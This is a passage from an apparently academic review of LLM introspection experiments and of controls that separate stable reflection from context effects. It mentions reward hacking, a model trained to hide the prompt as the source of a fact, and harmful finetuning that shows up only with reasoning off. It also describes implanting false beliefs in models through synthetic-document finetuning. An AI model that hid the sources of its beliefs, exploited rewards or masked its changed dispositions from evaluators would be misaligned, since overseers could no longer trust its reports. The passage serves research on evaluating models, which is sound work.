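Later experiments suggest that models are better at detecting an injected concept than at naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At each model's most successful layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Neither reported an injection when there was none, although there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

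Of Qwen's wrong guesses about the planted concept, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things. If the models had partly recognised the planted concept, these guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up an explanation of what it is.

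Some of the detections may not be genuine either. With one of the more effective settings, Qwen also said in 29 per cent of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards "yes" does not explain the whole effect. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

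*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the distinction between noticing and naming. It found that, in open models, the two relied mostly on different parts of the network. Detection appeared only after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Features that respond to the injection suppressed other features that normally lead the model to say "no". The paper's conference abstract adds that removing the model's tendency to refuse requests improved detection by about 50 per cent, and adding a specially trained vector improved it by about 75 per cent. Models may therefore have more access to their states than their ordinary replies show.

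The finding does not extend to all models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked small models whether they detected an injected thought, along with unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Injections raised the probability of "yes" just as much for the unrelated questions, so these models showed no sign of detecting the injected thought itself.

The evidence supports the view that some large models have limited access to their internal states, which is more than Boggia's account allows. But an explanation such as "I forgot the century rule" requires a model to identify what went wrong, and identifying a planted concept was the weaker of the two abilities. These experiments also used artificial changes to hidden states, and none tested whether a model could correctly explain why it had given a wrong answer.

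## Tests that separate stable reasoning from context effects

A model's explanation of why it changed an answer may be wrong, so researchers have to vary the text around a reflection and compare the answers to find out what the reflection did. A single experiment can test the continuation reading (the model keeps agreeing with its context) against the elicitation reading (the review brings out what the weights already contained), but it needs many controls because most individual results fit both readings.

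### The design

A researcher starts with 200 questions that have checkable answers and rest on different principles, such as the leap-year rule for century years. The model should answer some of them inconsistently, so that there is something to stabilise, and should usually get some of them wrong. The researcher chooses the questions from earlier runs, because the model will seem to improve on any second attempt at questions chosen because it just failed them.

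The model answers each question, receives a reflection prompt and writes a reflection. The researcher then makes two copies of the conversation and asks the question again in each, using a different new wording each time. The copies are separate so that neither new answer can influence the other. The researcher records accuracy and agreement, which is the share of questions on which the two new answers match. To measure responsiveness, the researcher makes further copies and adds either good evidence against the answer or only the statement "You are wrong".

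Each control changes one feature of this procedure.

| Control | What the researcher does | Continuation predicts | Elicitation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Asks again in new conversations, without reflection | Answers vary as before | Answers vary as before, but some are already right |
| Neutral text | Replaces the reflection with irrelevant text of equal length | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
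| Hidden earlier answer | Removes every statement of the answer but keeps the reasoning | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Swapped speaker | Labels the reflection as the user's or another model's | The gain shrinks | The gain stays about the same |
| Reversed framing | Has the user favour "yes" in one copy and "no" in another | Answers follow the user | Both copies reach the same answer |
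| False accusation | Says that two compatible answers contradict each other | The model withdraws one | The model checks and keeps both |
| Different starting answers | Writes opening replies for "yes" and for "no" | Each conversation keeps its starting answer | Conversations end at the same answer |
| Reset | Deletes everything and runs the whole reflection again | New reflections settle on different answers | New reflections settle on the same answer |
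| Transplant | Inserts another model's reflection, sound or unsound | Both kinds work equally well | Sound reflections work better |
| New questions | Asks about cases where the same principle gives a different answer | The model repeats the old answer | The model applies the principle |
| Actions | Asks for work that depends on the answer | The work may conflict with the stated answer | The work changes along with the answer |

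The experiment needs at least 48,000 answers to test the reflection and these 11 controls, in two wordings with ten runs each. This is practical, since *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used 84,088 model calls to study how a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones.

### Ordinary variation and neutral text

Resampling a model under the same conditions shows how much its answers vary by chance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compared each model with itself. On 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. If agreement rose by 3 points after reflection on a test of that size, the rise would not be evidence that reflection had an effect.

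Results can vary between runs even at temperature zero. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited one earlier reply in each of 60 recorded conversations and ran each edited conversation three times at that setting. Only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs.

Replacing text with neutral text tests whether any extra text would have produced the same gain. Li and colleagues did this with conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." and had it write the last reply again. Across 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match the length of the original reply raised the score by 0.068, so the shorter history did not explain the gain. In a smaller test, they had the model write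 the last reply again without editing the history, to separate the effect of the edit from the luck of a second try.

Matching length is difficult. Li and colleagues matched the number of words, but the number of tokens still differed greatly. A page of "Acknowledged." is also unusual output for a model. Balanced text is not always neutral either. Temkit asked models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals after a series of earlier verdicts, and even an equal mix of "yes" and "no" made the models more likely to answer "no".

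Replacing a model's reasoning with text on another topic can make the model stop answering the question. When Kaplan substituted a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, most of the model's answers were about the trip. Repeated dots did not have this effect. Researchers should therefore try at least two kinds of neutral text and check that the model still answers the question.

### The earlier answer and its apparent author

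Kumaran and colleagues tested models with their earlier answer hidden and with it attributed to another model, and Tsui moved planted errors between speakers. These controls are harder to apply to a whole reflection, because the remaining text can still imply what was removed. For example, deleting "1900 was not a leap year" does not hide the claim if the reasoning still includes the fact that February had 28 days that year. To check for this, a second model can try to guess the answer from the edited text.

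Swapping the speaker can also mislead when the gains are equal, because equal gains can have different causes. A model may keep to a reflection in its own turn to stay consistent, and accept the same reflection from a user out of deference. Testing unsound reflections from both speakers helps, because a model that defers to the user will accept those too.

To compare opening replies that argue for "yes" and for "no", a researcher can borrow a calculation from *What Would Falsify It?* (2026). The paper concerns hidden states that researchers move from one run of a model to another, but the arithmetic also works for text. Let Δ₁ be the change in the probability of "no" after the reply that argues for "no", and Δ₂ the change in that same probability after the reply that argues for "yes". Then

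G = (Δ₁ + Δ₂) / 2 and C = (Δ₁ − Δ₂) / 2.

If the probability of "no" is 0.60 at baseline, 0.95 after the first reply and 0.50 after the second, then Δ₁ is 0.35, Δ₂ is −0.10, G is 0.125 and C is 0.225. C measures how far the model follows whichever side the text takes, and G measures the shift common to both replies. An experiment with only one opening reply cannot separate them. In the original study, telling a model that an expert had recommended a nonexistent option produced a large effect, but none of it was specific to the cue under study.

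### Framing and false accusations

One test reverses the opinion that the user states before the reflection prompt. The user writes "I think 1900 was a leap year" in one copy of the conversation, "I don't think 1900 was a leap year" in another, and no opinion in a third. A user's opinion is weak evidence, so a small shift in the model's answer is reasonable on a doubtful question, but a large shift is unreasonable if the model can work out the answer for itself.

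The opinion may also affect later answers through the reflection that the model writes after reading it. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to measure this. The researchers used 40 multiple-choice problems on which a professor's hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each problem, they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, moved its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue from those sentences to an answer 100 times. A researcher could move a reflection in the same way from a conversation with the user's opinion to one without it.

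Falsely accusing a model of contradicting itself tests whether it checks what the user says. For example, the model answers that 1900 had 365 days and that 1904 had 366, and the user claims that these answers contradict each other. The tester should also make the same accusation, word for word, after answers that really conflict, to catch a model that always gives in.

In the closest existing experiment, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose the better of two responses and then told them, in a friendly tone, that they had chosen the other one. A control used the same wording but correctly stated which response the model had chosen. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33.0 per cent.

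Much of this resistance seems to have come from having the earlier reasoning in context. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false claims rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, although six models still rejected nearly every false claim. Resisting false claims also did not mean that models would resist pressure. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, the median acceptance rate was 91.4 per cent. Researchers should therefore test false claims with the earlier reasoning both visible and hidden, and test pressure separately.

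Scoring should not count an apology as a correction, because a model can apologise without changing its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that when a user disagreed, 58.7 per cent of replies that apologised kept the original claim, compared with 68.1 per cent of replies that did not apologise.

### Reset and transplant

Deleting a reflection restores the model's old probabilities whether the reflection was stable reasoning or an effect of context, so it is more informative to rerun the reflection many times from the beginning. Suppose that 60 of 100 conversations begin with "no" and 40 with "yes". If each reflection only entrenches the first answer, every conversation becomes internally consistent, but two conversations picked at random still agree only 52 per cent of the time. If reflection brings 95 of the 100 to "no", two of them agree about 90 per cent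 of the time. Measuring consistency only within single conversations would miss this difference.

A reset can mislead if it removes information the question needs or leaves part of the context in place, as Kim and colleagues' persona reset did. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation with answers to that message alone, and an estimated 44.7 per cent differed materially. The full conversation produced the better answer in 36.2 per cent of cases and the worse one in 6.0 per cent. When context changed the answer, it usually improved it, so the questions in a reset test have to make sense on their own.

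Moving a reflection to a fresh copy of the same model tests nothing if the rest of the text is also the same. The test has to involve a second model, as when Woolford and Suzuki had one model continue a session that another had begun. Tao and colleagues reassigned first answers at random among annotators of the same type, which avoids matching a model with answers that happen to suit it. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) has a good scoring method, which counts separately the answers that borrowed reasoning corrects and those it makes wrong, and records whether two wrong answers match.

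Transplanted text could change a model's answer just by mentioning relevant words, even if it contains no argument. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) controlled for this by shuffling the tokens of a transplanted rationale. The diffusion models it tested followed a coherent rationale 27.7 percentage points more often than a shuffled one. Diffusion models fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right, but the control would work for any model.

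### New questions and actions

New questions should include cases where the principle gives a different answer. After a model reflects on whether 1900 was a leap year, asking about 1800 and 2100 is not enough, because a model that has learned to say "no" will get both right. The year 2000 was a leap year, so asking about it shows whether the model is applying the rule. However, this test is easy if the reflection states the whole rule, because a model could apply it from the context even if it had never seen the rule before. A harder version removes the rule from the context and asks the model to work through the new case step by step.

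To test actions, the researcher might ask for a timetable of daily medicine doses from 1 February to 31 March 1900, or a program that counts the days. The task must depend on the model's own answer, so the program should not use a standard date library, which would count correctly whatever the model had just said about 1900. The model should do the task in a separate copy of the conversation, without first being asked for its answer, because that answer would add another statement that the action could follow.

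### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher measures agreement between two wordings under four conditions, using a separate set of 200 independent questions for each condition.

| Text before the question | Agreement | Gain over the row above | 95 per cent interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | | |
| Neutral text | 0.74 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Another model's reflection | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
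| The model's own reflection | 0.88 | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 |

Without the controls in the two middle rows, the researcher would credit the whole 0.18 gain to self-reflection. The controls show that 0.04 of it comes from having any extra text, 0.11 comes from content that another model could have written equally well, and 0.03 appears only with the model's own reflection.

The last part is too small for this experiment to detect. For two separate sets of n questions with agreement p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

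SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

The standard error of the difference here is √[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 200] ≈ 0.034. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.03, from about −0.04 to 0.10, so the true difference could easily be zero. The same is true of the 0.04 from neutral text, but the 0.11 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

A paired design would use the same 200 questions in every condition. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because some questions are easy under every condition and others hard, and pairing removes that source of variation. Suppose the two answers agree only with the model's own reflection on 10 questions and only with the other model's reflection on 4. The difference is still 6 out of 200, or 0.03, but the standard error falls to

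√(14 − 6²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.019.

The interval now runs from about −0.01 to 0.07. It is just over half as wide as before but still includes zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03, the researcher would need about 600 questions with this paired design, or about 2,000 per condition if each condition used a separate set of questions.

Asking each question several times also helps detect smaller differences, up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Extra wordings of the same question add less information than new questions would, because their answers tend to be correlated. In Kaplan's data, this correlation made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large as it would be for independent questions.

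What the three parts mean depends on the texts chosen. If the other model is weak, its reflections will help less, and the part that seems specific to the model's own reflection will grow. The 0.11 could also come from copying, since most reflections state an answer. If an unsound reflection also raises agreement to 0.85 while accuracy falls, the model is agreeing with the text whether or not its reasoning is sound.

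*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how much better a judge model predicted another model's answers after being given written reasoning. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from material that was not specific to Llama.

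### How deeply models believe implanted facts

The most developed tests of this kind come from research that implants false facts in language models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 such facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league in 2022, while others contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

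The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts for each fact, making them as convincing as it could, and used the most effective one. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The third method, editing specific weights directly, performed poorly throughout.

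One of the three criteria Slocum and colleagues used to judge the depth of a belief was generality, which means that the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, not the usual 350°F, should use that temperature when it writes software for an oven and allow for the extra wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and training on documents both did well on generality, and the main exception was the most implausible facts.

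A belief is robust if it survives scrutiny and challenge. To test this, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, except where it contradicted basic knowledge.

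The third criterion is whether the model represents the fact internally the way it represents things it knows. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. It classified most implanted facts as true after either method. They then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, using implanted facts as examples. These identified most of the false facts, but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the fact, because a probe may respond to quirks of the training texts.

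Longer reasoning did little to change the trained beliefs. Qwen3-32B was told to look for contradictions and wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, but it reversed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example, it wrote that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

A follow-up paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), tried to make facts given in a prompt behave like facts learned in training. It counted a success only if the model acted on the false fact and never named the prompt as its source. An unmodified Qwen3-8B succeeded 9 per cent of the time on simple questions. When it went along with a fact, it nearly always said that the fact came from the prompt. The model was then trained on documents about 10,000 facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt for each document. After this training,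 it succeeded 86 per cent of the time with facts it had not seen in training. Under two rounds of contradiction, it still gave up a false fact more easily than models trained on that particular fact.

They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores further. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned to omit the prompt without believing the fact more deeply. Scores on the tests of reflection would become harder to trust for the same reason if a developer trained a model to pass them.

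### Applying the three criteria to reflection

The generality test applies well to reflection, but passing it is weak evidence of stable reasoning by itself. Facts given in prompts passed that test, yet models abandoned them when challenged, so a model that applies a rule from its reflection to other years may be relying entirely on the reflection's text. Belief tests may also fail to predict behaviour that matters. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which adapted the same tests, reports that synthetic documents did not prevent models from becoming misaligned after they learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards.

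Robustness needs a different definition, because the implanted facts were false and a model that held on to them scored well for ignoring the debater's good arguments. A reflective model should keep its answer when told only "You are wrong" but change it when given a good argument, such as the Gregorian rule.

The effects of reflection may be less fragile than prompted facts, which collapse under scrutiny. A prompt that gives the wrong oven temperature conflicts with what the model learned in training, so scrutiny pushes the model back towards its usual answer. A reflection that recalls the leap-year rule for century years agrees with what the model learned, so scrutiny should strengthen it. A further test could compare reflections with right and wrong conclusions under the same challenges. If both hold equally well, the model's answers probably depend mostly on the text of the reflection.

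Internal representation is the least useful of the three here. It requires access to the model's hidden states, and the standard probe could not distinguish a fact in the prompt from one learned in training, which is the distinction at issue.

### What a pattern of results can establish

No single test can separate stable reasoning from context effects. An answer that stays the same when the speaker changes may still depend on the user's framing, and one that passes both tests may still depend on the model's settings. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on sound advice. With reasoning switched on, the model trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers about self-interest at a rate 1.2 percentage points lower, which is within ordinary variation. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30.4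 points lower. Testing only with reasoning switched on would have missed a large change in the model's dispositions.

A study that finds no effect should also state a limit on the size of any difference. Kaplan placed 100 harmful exchanges in the context of an unmodified Qwen model, written as if the model had given the answers itself. The model's rate of acceptable answers about self-interest stayed within 2.5 points of its rate after sound exchanges, which is much more informative than reporting no significant difference. But the model also ran out of space before answering 55 of 790 questions, compared with none after sound exchanges. Excluding these cases from the agreement score could hide part of the context's effect.

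A model can also pass most of the tests by never changing its answer. Suppose it answers "no" to every question about leap years. Its answer about 1900 will stay the same after every reset, and also when the researcher hides its earlier answer, changes the speaker, reverses the framing or starts from "yes". It fails only when the researcher asks about 2000 or gives it good evidence that some other year was a leap year.

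A model can reason consistently and reach a stable answer that is wrong. Suppose it has learned the simpler rule that every fourth year is a leap year. It will say that 1900 was a leap year from any starting point, apply the same rule to 1800 and 2100, and write a program that gives February 1900 a 29th day. If it also changes its answer when the user quotes the Gregorian rule, it meets every condition for stabilisation, and only a comparison with the calendar shows that its original answer was wrong.
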